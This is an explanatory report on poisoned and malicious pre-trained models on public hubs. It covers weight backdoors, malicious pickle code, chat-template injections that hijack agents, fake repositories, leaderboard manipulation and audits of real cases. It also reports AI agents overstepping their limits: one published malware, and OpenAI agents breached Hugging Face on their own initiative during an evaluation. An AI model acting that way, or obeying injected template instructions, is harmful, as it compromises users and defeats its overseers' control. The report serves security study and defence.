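# Poisoned pre-trained models: who would release one, how and why

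## What is a poisoned pre-trained model?

A poisoned pre-trained model is a machine-learning model in which an attacker planted hidden behaviour before other people downloaded it. The behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine how it behaves. The model gives ordinary, useful answers almost all of the time, but under a condition that the attacker chose, it does something else, such as letting a spam message through or writing a flaw into a program. Security engineers have dealt with booby-trapped software for decades, but nobody can yet read the weights of a large model the way a programmer reads code.

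Concealment is part of the definition. Many publishers offer "uncensored" models, from which they have removed the safety training, but these do not count as poisoned here because the publishers advertise the change. A model that is biased or unreliable because its developer trained it badly does not count either.

### From the developer to the product

Today's language models are neural networks, programs that pass their input through layers of small processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch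 now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Most people who want their own language model therefore start from a base model, a pre-trained model that its developer has released for others to run or adapt.

There are several ways to adapt a pre-trained model, and each produces a derivative model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, such as a hospital's own reports. An adapter, most commonly LoRA, is a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Quantisation compresses the model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on a cheaper machine. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. The downstream task is the job for which a user deploys or adapts the model.

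People exchange base models and derivatives on model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload and download. Whoever uploads a model is its publisher, whether or not they trained it. The largest hub is Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of 3,273,389 public model repositories there in late November 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces one IBM language model to 146 derivatives over five generations. Only eighteen of them came directly from IBM's weights, and thirteen of those were compressed copies.

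Suppose a developer releases a base model. A volunteer fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations, compresses the result, packs it into a single file and uploads it under a name that still includes the developer's. A small furniture company searches the hub for a model that will run on its only server. It finds the volunteer's file, sees that thousands of people have downloaded it, and connects it to a chat window and its order database. The model is now one component of the product that customers talk to. The company may think of it as the developer's model, although the weights on its server came from the volunteer.

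Models often pass through a third party before they reach users. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that developers typically release weights at full precision and leave it to community members to make the compressed files that users run. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads on Hugging Face. The survey *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 8,164 compressed re-uploads of "uncensored" models against 3,471 originals, and 1,643 code repositories that integrate, recommend or default to such a model. Many users therefore depend on at least two strangers, the original developer and whoever repackaged the model, and usually focus on the better-known one.

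### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. What the model then does is called the payload.

Suppose a publisher trains a recipe assistant to add cinnamon to the recipe, whatever the dish, when a request contains the word "Tuesday". "Tuesday" is the trigger and the cinnamon is the payload. A tester who knows the trigger sends 200 requests containing the word and finds cinnamon in 188 of the recipes. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, is 188/200, or 94%. The tester then sends 200 requests without the word and gets recipes as good as any other model's, with cinnamon only where it belongs. A tester who didn't know the trigger and happened never to use the word would conclude that the model was sound.

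The attack success rate does not measure how often the trigger appears in real use. A backdoor that works every time does no harm if nobody types its trigger word, so the choice of trigger matters as much to an attacker as the reliability of the payload. A trigger can be a word, a date, a topic, or the model's access to some tool.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, brought the idea to deep learning, with classifiers that sort images. They stated the attacker's problem as two conditions. The user keeps a private set of test images and accepts a model only if its accuracy on them reaches some threshold a*. Write F for the honestly trained network and F′ for the poisoned one. The attacker, who cannot see the test images, needs weights such that

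- the accuracy of F′ on the user's test images is at least a*, and
- F′(x) differs from F(x) for every input x that contains the trigger.

Ordinary testing misses the poisoning because of the first condition. The user's images contain no trigger, so the model scores well on them, as the attacker intended.

Their best-known experiment used American traffic signs, with a small sticker as the trigger. The poisoned classifiers classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, depending on which sticker was used. On clean images their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the unpoisoned classifier. Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the sign was misclassified in the same way. They found groups of units in the network that became active only when the sticker was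 present. The network had in effect learned to detect the sticker as well as classify signs, without any change to its architecture that a user might notice.

They then simulated a user who downloads the American classifier and retrains it on Swedish signs. The retrained classifier scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than one built on clean weights. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the one built on clean weights. Strengthening the backdoor lowered the score on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also reduced accuracy on clean signs. The backdoor partly survived retraining, but it now made the classifier more prone to errors, which is a much weaker effect than reliably making it read a stop sign as a speed limit. The retraining also replaced only the last layers of the network and left the earlier ones, which contained the sticker detector, unchanged.

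In 2017 the most popular source of pre-trained models was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that listed 39 of them. Language models soon made it normal to download pre-trained weights. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) asked whether people could trust language-model weights from a public source, and their experiments with text classifiers suggested that they could not.

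### Three places where a download can go wrong

A model download contains more than weights, and an attacker can tamper with the code, the chat template or the weights. The defences for each are so different that a warning about "malicious models" means little unless the reader knows which part is affected.

A poisoned model can carry malicious code in its file. For years the usual format for weights was pickle, a general way of saving data in the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the computer carries them out when it opens the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that these instructions can include arbitrary code, so merely loading the model can run an attacker's program, even if nothing is wrong with the model itself.

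Hugging Face designed a replacement format, safetensors. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, such a file holds a short header and blocks of numbers, and loading it cannot run code. The format does not protect against malicious scripts that a publisher places beside the weights, as in the case that HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes. Loading software can also have flaws. In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reported three, since fixed, that let a crafted repository run code despite a check meant to prevent it.

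A **chat template** is a small script that ships with a language model and runs before every reply. It turns the conversation into one continuous run of text and marks which parts come from the user, because the model has no built-in way to tell who is speaking. An attacker can add a rule that puts a hidden instruction at the start of the text whenever the user's message contains the trigger. The model then follows the instruction as though it came from whoever set up the system.

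Fogel and colleagues describe a download as a pair (θ, T), where θ is the weights and T the template. Their attacker publishes (θ, T′), which has the same weights but a hidden instruction in the template, and doesn't need to know how to train a model. In their tests on eighteen models, the instruction cut factual accuracy on triggered questions from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable change on other questions. Safetensors doesn't prevent this, since models in that format carry the same kind of template in a separate file, as Düzgün notes. However, a template is readable text, so someone who suspects it can compare it with the developer's original and restore the original.

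An attacker who alters the **weights** publishes (θ′, T), and only this makes a poisoned model in the strict sense. Harmful code or an altered template makes a malicious model file instead, even when the victim suffers the same harm. In research on detecting backdoors from February 2026, Microsoft similarly distinguished malware in a model's code from behaviour that the model has learned.

A safe file format does not remove a backdoor from this third place, the weights. The format guarantees only that the file contains nothing but numbers, which is true of both θ and θ′ because a backdoor in the weights is itself made of numbers. Saving a poisoned model as safetensors therefore preserves the backdoor along with everything else the model has learned. Digital signatures do not rule out a backdoor either. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a signed upload proves where a file came from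 but not that it is safe, and a publisher who poisoned a model can sign it truthfully.

Making a poisoned model is easily confused with data poisoning. The maker of a poisoned model controls the training or alters the weights afterwards. In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in data that another developer will train on, and that developer may then unknowingly release a poisoned model.

### What a threat model must state

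Whether poisoned models should worry a particular user depends on the threat model, which states who is attacking, what they want, what they know and can do, and whom they target. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For downloaded models, it helps to state the actor, the goal, the route by which the model reaches victims, what the attacker knows about how victims will use it, and the victim's habits. The victim's habits are listed separately because the attacker has no control over the file after handing it over. The victim chooses the model, may retrain it, tests it in some way and decides what it can access.

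Two cases show how much the answers can differ. In the first, a company downloads a base model and fine-tunes it into a spam filter, a task that Kurita and colleagues included in their experiments. In the second, a programmer downloads a model advertised for coding and runs it unchanged as an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a command line. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) built such an agent in the laboratory. It was safe to load and harmless in a plain chat window, but it leaked a secret from its environment once it had a command line.

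| | Spam filter, fine-tuned by the victim | Coding agent, run as downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A spammer, or someone who sells to spammers | A thief of passwords and access keys |
| Goal | Marked messages reach the inbox | The agent leaks a secret or runs a harmful command |
| Route | A base model, or a copy of one, that looks like a good starting point | A ready-made derivative model that promises good coding |
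| Attacker's knowledge | The downstream task, and roughly what data the victim will use | That the model will have access to a command line |
| Victim's habits | Retrains the weights; measures accuracy on ordinary mail | Retrains nothing; lets the agent run commands without approval |

The spammer can easily insert the trigger, because spammers write the messages that the filter classifies and can put any word they like into them. Making the backdoor last until then is harder, because the company's fine-tuning changes the weights after the attacker has released them and may weaken or erase the backdoor, even though nobody at the company intends it as a defence. The attacker's gain is also modest, since a filter has only two possible outputs and the worst it can do is choose the wrong one.

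The thief's situation is nearly the reverse. The programmer doesn't fine-tune the model, so it runs with the same weights the thief tested. But the thief cannot type into the programmer's window and must find a trigger that the programmer's own setup will supply, such as the presence of the command line. The payload can do far more harm because an agent can take actions. The harm also depends heavily on precautions that the thief does not control. A programmer who approves each command by hand, or who keeps access keys off the machine where the agent runs, may download the same poisoned weights and lose nothing.

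## How could a poisoned model reach users through a public hub?

Anyone with a free account can upload a poisoned model to a public hub, but getting people to download it is much harder. By August 2026, about 86% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's own figures. Just 1.5% of repositories, the folders that hold a model's files, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. An attacker who uploads a coding model under an unknown name will probably reach almost nobody. To find victims, the attacker has to use the reputation of a model people already want or take over an address they already use.

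### How users choose a model

Software usually selects a model by name alone. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a program requests an address in the form Author/ModelName from the hub and by default downloads the latest version of whatever is there. A programmer may write that address once and not look at it again for years. Coding agents now use the hub too, so nobody may look at the model's page.

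People who browse the hub see the publisher's description, a download count, a number of likes and a list of trending models. An attacker writes the description and can inflate the counts and the model's place on the trending list. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that in late November 2026 the security company JFrog found 175 Hugging Face accounts with 3,501 pages advertising fake game-cheat tools. The pages led to repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the attackers' accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes.

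Users also choose models by their benchmark scores. Leaderboards rank models by their results on standard tests or by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) examined 24 leaderboards in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*. Twelve of them both accepted models from outsiders and published their test material. Access to that material makes the attacker's job easier than in BadNets, where the poisoned classifier had to pass a test on images that the attacker could not see.

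Suri and colleagues then built a training procedure, TrojanClimb, that rewards a model for showing the planted behaviour, staying generally useful and doing well on the leaderboard. For leaderboards with votes, it can also give the model's answers a recognisable style, so that the attacker knows which anonymous answer to vote for. Their poisoned models for text, search, speech and images remained good enough to rank highly. It is less clear how many users a high rank would bring. Suri and colleagues point to Dolphin, which had nearly 1.5 million downloads in May 2025 with no institution behind it, but its rank is only one possible reason for those downloads.

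### Look-alike names and false mirrors

The easiest way is to imitate a known developer. The attacker needs only a free account with a plausible name and a copy of the real model's description. To the victim, the page looks like the developer's own or like a "mirror" holding an exact copy of the original. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face* describes an earlier example, an account called "facebook-llama" that was unconnected to Meta, Facebook's parent company and the developer of the Llama models. The account's repositories contained code that ran when a user loaded them.

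In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. An account called Open-OSS then imitated the release by publishing a repository under the same model name. HiddenLayer, the security company that exposed the repository on 7 May, found that the publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's genuine documentation. The one difference was that the copy told users to download the repository and run a script to start the model.

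The script first ran decoy code that imitated a model being set up. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, which let the attacker change the attack at any time without touching the repository. On Windows, the command installed a program that collected saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys developers use to log in to other machines. On Mac and Linux, it failed silently.

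The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and three digits, 153 had names that combined an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fit neither pattern. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another publisher, which had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April. Most of these repositories posed as compressed, merged or "uncensored" versions of popular models.

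Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it. According to The Hacker News (2026), part of the infrastructure also connects to ValleyRAT, a remote-control program that researchers attribute to a Chinese hacking group called Silver Fox. HiddenLayer says only that the campaigns may be linked.

This attack used a malicious model file, and the weights played no part in it. But the copied page, the fake likes and the trending list would promote a poisoned model just as well. An early takedown would do less to stop a poisoned model, because the hub can't delete the copies on users' machines, where a backdoor can stay inactive until its trigger occurs. Users who hear about the fraud can delete their copies, so the attacker still has reason to avoid attention.

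In October 2026 another company, Pluto Security, found a larger set of fakes. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, which together had more than 32,000 downloads. They posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular one had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model.

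The attack worked only if the user had allowed the repository's own code to run during loading. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) calls this option a critical security concern on several hubs. In Pluto's case, the code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and some versions also opened remote access to the machine. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 new repositories appeared a few days later. The attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

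Attackers can now automate this work as well. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), citing JFrog's research, reports that on 24 November 2026 an AI agent published a fake "tuned" version of Llama that contained a password stealer. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the stealer ran on the agent's own machine and exposed the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim. However, the account had taken only five hours to return under a new name with another fake.

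### Why a download count is not a victim count

Pluto Security warned that its download figures did not equal the number of infected servers, and the way Hugging Face counts downloads helps explain why. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files in each repository, usually a small settings file, as a download, even if the request retrieves only information about the file and not the file itself.

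A model's download count can overstate how many people use it. If a company's test server requests the model's settings file 40 times a day, it adds 1,200 downloads in thirty days, although the company is a single user and may never have put the model to work. An attacker can send such requests on purpose. The count can also be too low. *Models Download Stats* lists the files whose requests the hub counts as downloads. According to *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a thread in the hub's forum, a program that fetches only the weights can miss these files, leaving the count at zero.

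Likes do not correct for this, because they measure something different from downloads. The AI Wire reports that only one model is among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked on Hugging Face. A small model for text search had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months and 5,156 likes. Most of those downloads must come from software that requests the model repeatedly.

Even an exact count of the people who downloaded a poisoned model would be higher than the number harmed. For the attack to work, the person has to run the model, any trigger has to occur, and the model needs access to something the attacker wants. The fake Qwen2 models needed no trigger, and Pluto's researchers saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment. The machines stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had stepped in.

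### Derivatives from strangers

An attacker who publishes a derivative model doesn't have to deceive users about who published it, as they would with a look-alike, because users expect derivatives to come from strangers. Derivatives made up about 38% of downloads of text-generation models on Hugging Face in May 2025 (82.8 million of 220.4 million), according to Suri and colleagues. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

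A **specialised or "uncensored" derivative** offers something that the original developer does not. The attacker needs enough skill to fine-tune or edit a model, and a group of users who are dissatisfied with the official version. Because the derivative openly differs from the original, these users have an innocent explanation for odd behaviour and often no official version to compare it with. One uncensored version of a Qwen model had 30,000 downloads in May 2025. Attackers have noticed this demand, and all five malicious models in Düzgün's scan posed as "uncensored". ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that one publisher added the working trap in an update, after people had already downloaded the files.

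When a developer releases a popular model, an attacker can quickly upload a **compressed conversion** with a backdoor inside. The victim sees the developer's model name followed by some technical abbreviations. One individual's compressed copy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads in May 2025, almost as many as Microsoft's original with 316,000. Because compression changes the stored numbers, a user can't tell whether someone has tampered with the file by comparing it with the original.

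Third parties publish nearly all GGUF conversions of Qwen models. GGUF is a format that packs a model into a single file for use on local machines. The AI Wire counts 28,531 GGUF versions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published 54. These figures count repositories, and the official versions may get a disproportionate share of downloads. A newcomer also competes with converters users already know, such as Unsloth, which is now the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. An attacker with little skill could spend months publishing clean conversions to build a similar reputation.

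An **adapter** lets the attacker poison a model without changing the original weights. The victim downloads the genuine base model from its developer and adds the attacker's small file, for instance to give the model a certain writing style. The adapter has to match the base model, so the attacker must pick a popular base model. In figures from Suri and colleagues, adapters made up only 0.01% of text-generation downloads, so a poisoned one would reach very few language model users. They made up 3.3% of image-generation downloads, or roughly 900,000 in a month.

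### Taking over a trusted address

An attacker can also put a poisoned model at an address that users already trust. This can happen without a break-in if the original publisher has deleted their account. When Unit 42 investigated, Hugging Face let anyone register the name of a deleted account. An attacker could then create a model with the old title and wait for programs that still requested it.

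The danger is harder to notice if the publisher moved its models to a new account before it deleted the old one. Hugging Face forwards requests from the old address to the new one, so users' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to change them. Once an attacker registers the old name, the forwarding stops and the same programs receive the attacker's files. If the publisher had deleted the models instead of moving them, users would have seen an error before the attacker took the name.

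Unit 42 tested whether an attacker could reuse abandoned Hugging Face account names to reach users of two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services still offered models from accounts that no longer existed. For each test, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model with code that opened remote access, and gained access to the machine where the service ran it. They also found thousands of GitHub repositories with code that requested models from account names that anyone could register. Google has checked daily for models from abandoned accounts since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025.

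These tests used malicious code, but the same method would also have delivered altered weights. The attacker is limited to abandoned names that people still request. Leading developers rarely delete their accounts, so this method works mainly for older models and models from organisations that have closed, merged or changed their name.

A **stolen upload credential** gives the attacker control over an account that is still in use. Anyone with the publisher's password, token or key can upload a new version, which users see as a routine update from a publisher they may have relied on for years. The attacker needs to steal the credential from a publisher with an audience. The program in the privacy-filter case collected login keys and browser sessions from people who try out new models, some of whom probably publish models too. HiddenLayer reported no case in which the thieves then altered a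 victim's model. If they did, the real owner might notice an update that nobody on the team made.

A **breach of the hub** could affect the most users, since an intruder with enough control over its systems could replace almost any model while leaving the name, publisher and download count unchanged. A breach takes far more skill than registering an account, but OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to The AI Wire's summary of Hugging Face's report, the company called it the first known sustained intrusion by an autonomous agent acting on its own initiative.

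Users can protect themselves against most substitutions by pinning a model, which means that their program requests one exact version instead of the latest. The program then does not accept the new files if an attacker registers an abandoned name or uploads an update with a stolen key. Unit 42 recommends pinning and also advises companies to keep their own copy of any model they depend on. Neither step helps if the chosen version was already poisoned.

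### How a flaw passes to derivatives

A poisoned model can also reach people who never download it, through the models and products that others build from it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced this spread for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. The warnings mostly concerned unsafe files rather than backdoors in the weights, but the figures are still a useful guide to how widely people reuse a model despite a public warning.

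The researchers found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) mentioned in code across 5,040 GitHub repositories. Some of these uses are harmless. For example, the most frequently mentioned model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Far fewer of the flagged models, 136, had served as the starting point for other models. These 419 derivatives had 22,963 downloads in total, and the database had flagged 43 of them as well.

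One of the flagged models, a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads and 24 derivatives. Only four of the 24 had switched to the safetensors format, which removes any malicious code in the old file but not a backdoor in the weights. Fine-tuning might weaken such a backdoor, so the 419 derivatives are only a rough indication of how far a poisoned model would spread.

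Users do little to stop a poisoned model from reaching them. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 program files that used flagged models and found no recurring pattern of code that checked where a model came from. Some engineers already knew of the danger and had mentioned BadNets among their worries in interviews for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023).

### Base models or derivatives?

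Attackers who don't train a model from scratch have to alter someone else's. They can deliver the altered weights in place of the developer's own base model by taking over an abandoned account name, using a stolen credential or breaching the hub, because each puts their files at the genuine address. A look-alike repository can pass off an altered copy as the base model, but only to users who don't check the publisher's name. Attackers can also release specialised models, compressed conversions and adapters, which users receive as derivatives rather than as the base model.

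The routes that deliver derivatives are the most plausible. The attacker doesn't need a break-in or an abandoned name, and can choose which model to imitate or convert. The takeover routes could spread a backdoor much further. Qwen's models alone have 151,448 derivatives, so a backdoor in one of its popular base models could spread to thousands of others. A compressed copy usually has few or no descendants, because people make such copies to run them and use the full-precision weights for further training.

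This changes which attacks in the research literature deserve the most concern. If the company in the spam-filter example is careful, it will download its base model from the developer's own account, which is hard for an attacker to compromise. The programmer who wants a coding agent for a laptop is easier to reach, because they may well choose a stranger's compressed or specialised version of a model.

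## Has anyone distributed a model with a backdoor in its weights?

Researchers have openly distributed models with backdoors in their weights, but nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which an attacker did it to harm the people who downloaded the model. In the recorded attacks as of early December 2026, the harm came from code in the download or from an altered chat template. Two text classifiers on Hugging Face are still under suspicion, but nobody has established what is wrong with them.

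Two reports have headlines that can suggest tampering with a model's weights, but neither describes it. The confusion is partly because security companies also use "backdoor" for a program that lets an attacker into a computer. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, from 2024, describes a pickle file on the hub that ran code when a user loaded it and gave the attacker control of the machine. The "poisoned AI models" in ThreatRoundup's headline of December 2026 had altered templates, and some also carried a hidden program.

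### Malicious code in model files

Most recorded cases are like JFrog's. In 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, found two models with malicious code that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. The models did not imitate any popular model and looked more like a test of the technique than an attack.

Tests of this kind inflate the published counts. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) examined 84 files from a standard collection of malicious models. Sixteen did nothing more harmful than print text, and four wrote harmless files, including one named YOUAREHACKED.txt.

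Ali and Case built a detector called ModelShield, which loads each model, runs it on an invented input and records what happens on the computer, such as files opened, programs started and connections made. They ran it on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, but they describe only two of these as real-world malware. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two real-world samples. That makes four real attacks in about 329,000 models, or about one in 82,000.

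All four relied on code in the file. One posed as a version of Qwen2 whose weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes. It opened remote access to the victim's machine and had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield caught it. Another posed as an adapter and sent information about the victim's computer to outside servers. Ali (2026) reports in *Malicious ML Model Report* that Hugging Face had flagged that repository as unsafe but people could still download it on 5 May. The other two posed as versions of Llama and MiniLM, a small text model.

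ModelShield would almost certainly miss a backdoor in the weights. A poisoned spam filter that lets a marked message through does not open a file or contact a server, so ModelShield would have nothing unusual to record. The invented input is also unlikely to contain the trigger.

### Altered chat templates

Attackers turned to templates more recently. Pillar Security (2025) showed in July that an attacker could hide conditional instructions in the template inside a GGUF file while the model's page on the hub displayed a clean one. A month earlier, the company had reported this to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally. Pillar says the platforms did not consider it a vulnerability of their own and left users to vet what they download.

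Ariel Fogel, who led that work, and colleagues then ran the tests on eighteen models described earlier. They could lower the models' factual accuracy and also make them recommend a web address of the attacker's choice. The address appeared in about 90% of triggered answers and in none of the others. They repeated the tests on three models with four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model file. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average, so switching engines does not protect against the attack.

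The same method worked on agents. Fogel and colleagues had a shopping agent buy two items from a mock store, using a template that added a hidden instruction when the checkout form appeared. In all four trials the agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, the attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of triggered runs with two of the models but only 19% with a third, Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B reasons at length before acting, and it often focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens before it got to the attacker's. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans.

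Those were laboratory results, and the first large search for real cases found none. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson used software from the data company Splunk to examine about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026. Removing duplicates left roughly 50 templates to read, and Hodgkinson called the attack "plausible but currently unexploited". Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on the hub, so Hodgkinson may have missed some variants when removing duplicates.

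A later audit, *Canary*, covered 185,000 GGUF models and found 24 dangerous templates. Twenty were written to run code on the user's computer through a flaw in the loading software. The other four only changed what the model wrote. The clearest example inserted a link and told the model not to mention the instruction. It came from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been another experiment.

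### The scan of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. On the security site Malspark, Düzgün describes them as the first template attacks seen outside the laboratory.

An account called Mir2k had published two of the five, which had 1,946 of the downloads. Its attack had two parts. One was a Windows program added to the end of a GGUF file, after the last block of weights. The software that runs the model reads only the blocks whose locations are listed in an index at the start of the file, so the model loaded and answered normally, and the program did nothing.

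The template was written to make the model begin every reply with a line of text that looked like a technical instruction. If the user copied that line into the command window, the computer extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program stole browser passwords, targeted cryptocurrency wallets, recorded keystrokes and could switch on the webcam.

According to ThreatRoundup, Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty placeholders named after models that people expected to appear soon. The other two got their altered templates in an update on 26 November, so earlier copies contained the program but no instruction for the user to run it.

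The other account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, with 482 downloads. When the user's message contained a very common phrase, their template added a fake system instruction for an agent with command-line access to download and run a script, without the user having to copy anything. Düzgün could not recover everything the script would have installed.

The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that figure is the number of downloads. Most of those downloads did harm only if the user had the later template and also followed a strange instruction. According to 黃's Hong Kong news report, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, when the download count stood at 2,807.

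Five in 3,273,389 repositories is about one in 655,000. Many repositories hold models without a chat template, however, and the scan covered 572,184 templates, so the rate among templates is about one in 114,000.

Neither figure is the rate at which people upload malicious models. The scan counted what was online on one day, after Hugging Face had removed the 31 fake Qwen2 repositories from October and the 13 that an AI agent's account had published that same week. Düzgün's method also looks for suspicious templates and appended data, so it would have missed an attack like the fake privacy filter, which relied on a separate script.

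The scan did not test weights. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a clean file from a malicious one, but it copies the weights unchanged, along with any backdoor in them. The other large scans did not test weights either, including MalHug and ModelTracer, two earlier ones listed in *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026).

| Scan | What it examined | Models | Counted as malicious or dangerous |
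|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | Code in files | 705,000 or 760,000 (accounts differ) | 91 |
| ModelTracer | Behaviour of the computer during loading | 12,793 | 14 |
| Ali and Case, to August 2026 | Behaviour of the computer during loading and use | about 329,000 on Hugging Face | 146, of which 4 real-world malware |
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | Templates | about 156,000 | 0 |
| *Canary*, 2026 | Templates | 185,000 | 24 |
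| Düzgün, November 2026 | Templates and appended data | 3,273,389 | 5 |

### Suspected and demonstrated backdoors in weights

The best-known demonstration is PoisonGPT. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it gave a false answer about who first walked on the moon. Mithril uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name, then published an account of what it had done to draw attention to the danger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites this as proof that such attacks have "already happened in the wild". PoisonGPT does show that the attack is possible, since anyone could have downloaded the model, but a demonstration that the company itself disclosed isn't evidence that criminals use the attack.

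Other researchers openly label the backdoored models they publish. Lujia's *backdoored_bert* has been on Hugging Face for years, and the page for another, *Backdoored Model*, carries a warning not to use it in a real product. These labelled models don't count as poisoned, but they confirm that Hugging Face will host backdoored weights for a long time.

The most serious suspicion comes from a post on Hugging Face's forum. A researcher had run a new backdoor detector on models from the hub and reported that two probably contained backdoors. Both were based on BERT, an older language model that people often fine-tune to sort text. One, *bert-toxic-comment-classification* (JungleLee, 2023), flags abusive comments, and the other judges whether film reviews are positive or negative.

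The researcher found that almost any text with certain patterns, such as repeated phrases or particular sentence structures, made the two models give the wrong answer. The first model failed to flag an abusive comment written in that style, although most other classifiers recognised it as abusive. Ordinary models did not have this weakness, so the researcher concluded that an attacker must have planted it.

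That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A classifier can learn a false rule by accident, for example if most of the repetitive comments in its training data happened to be harmless. *Report for JiaqiLee/imdb-finetuned-bert-base-uncased*, an automated check by giskard-bot, found that adding typing errors changed the film-review model's classification of 100 of 800 texts. A model that fragile may well have other weaknesses that nobody planted. But published attacks do use writing style as a trigger, because it looks natural.

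The post had little visible effect. The software security company Mend.io lists the film-review model in its vulnerability database as *WS-2024-0004* (2026). The entry rates the problem 8.7 out of 10, repeats the suspicion that an attacker was responsible and lists no fix. The comment classifier was still online almost two years after its upload, and Hugging Face marked its files "Safe". The label means that scanners found no malicious code or malware in the files, but the post had not alleged either.

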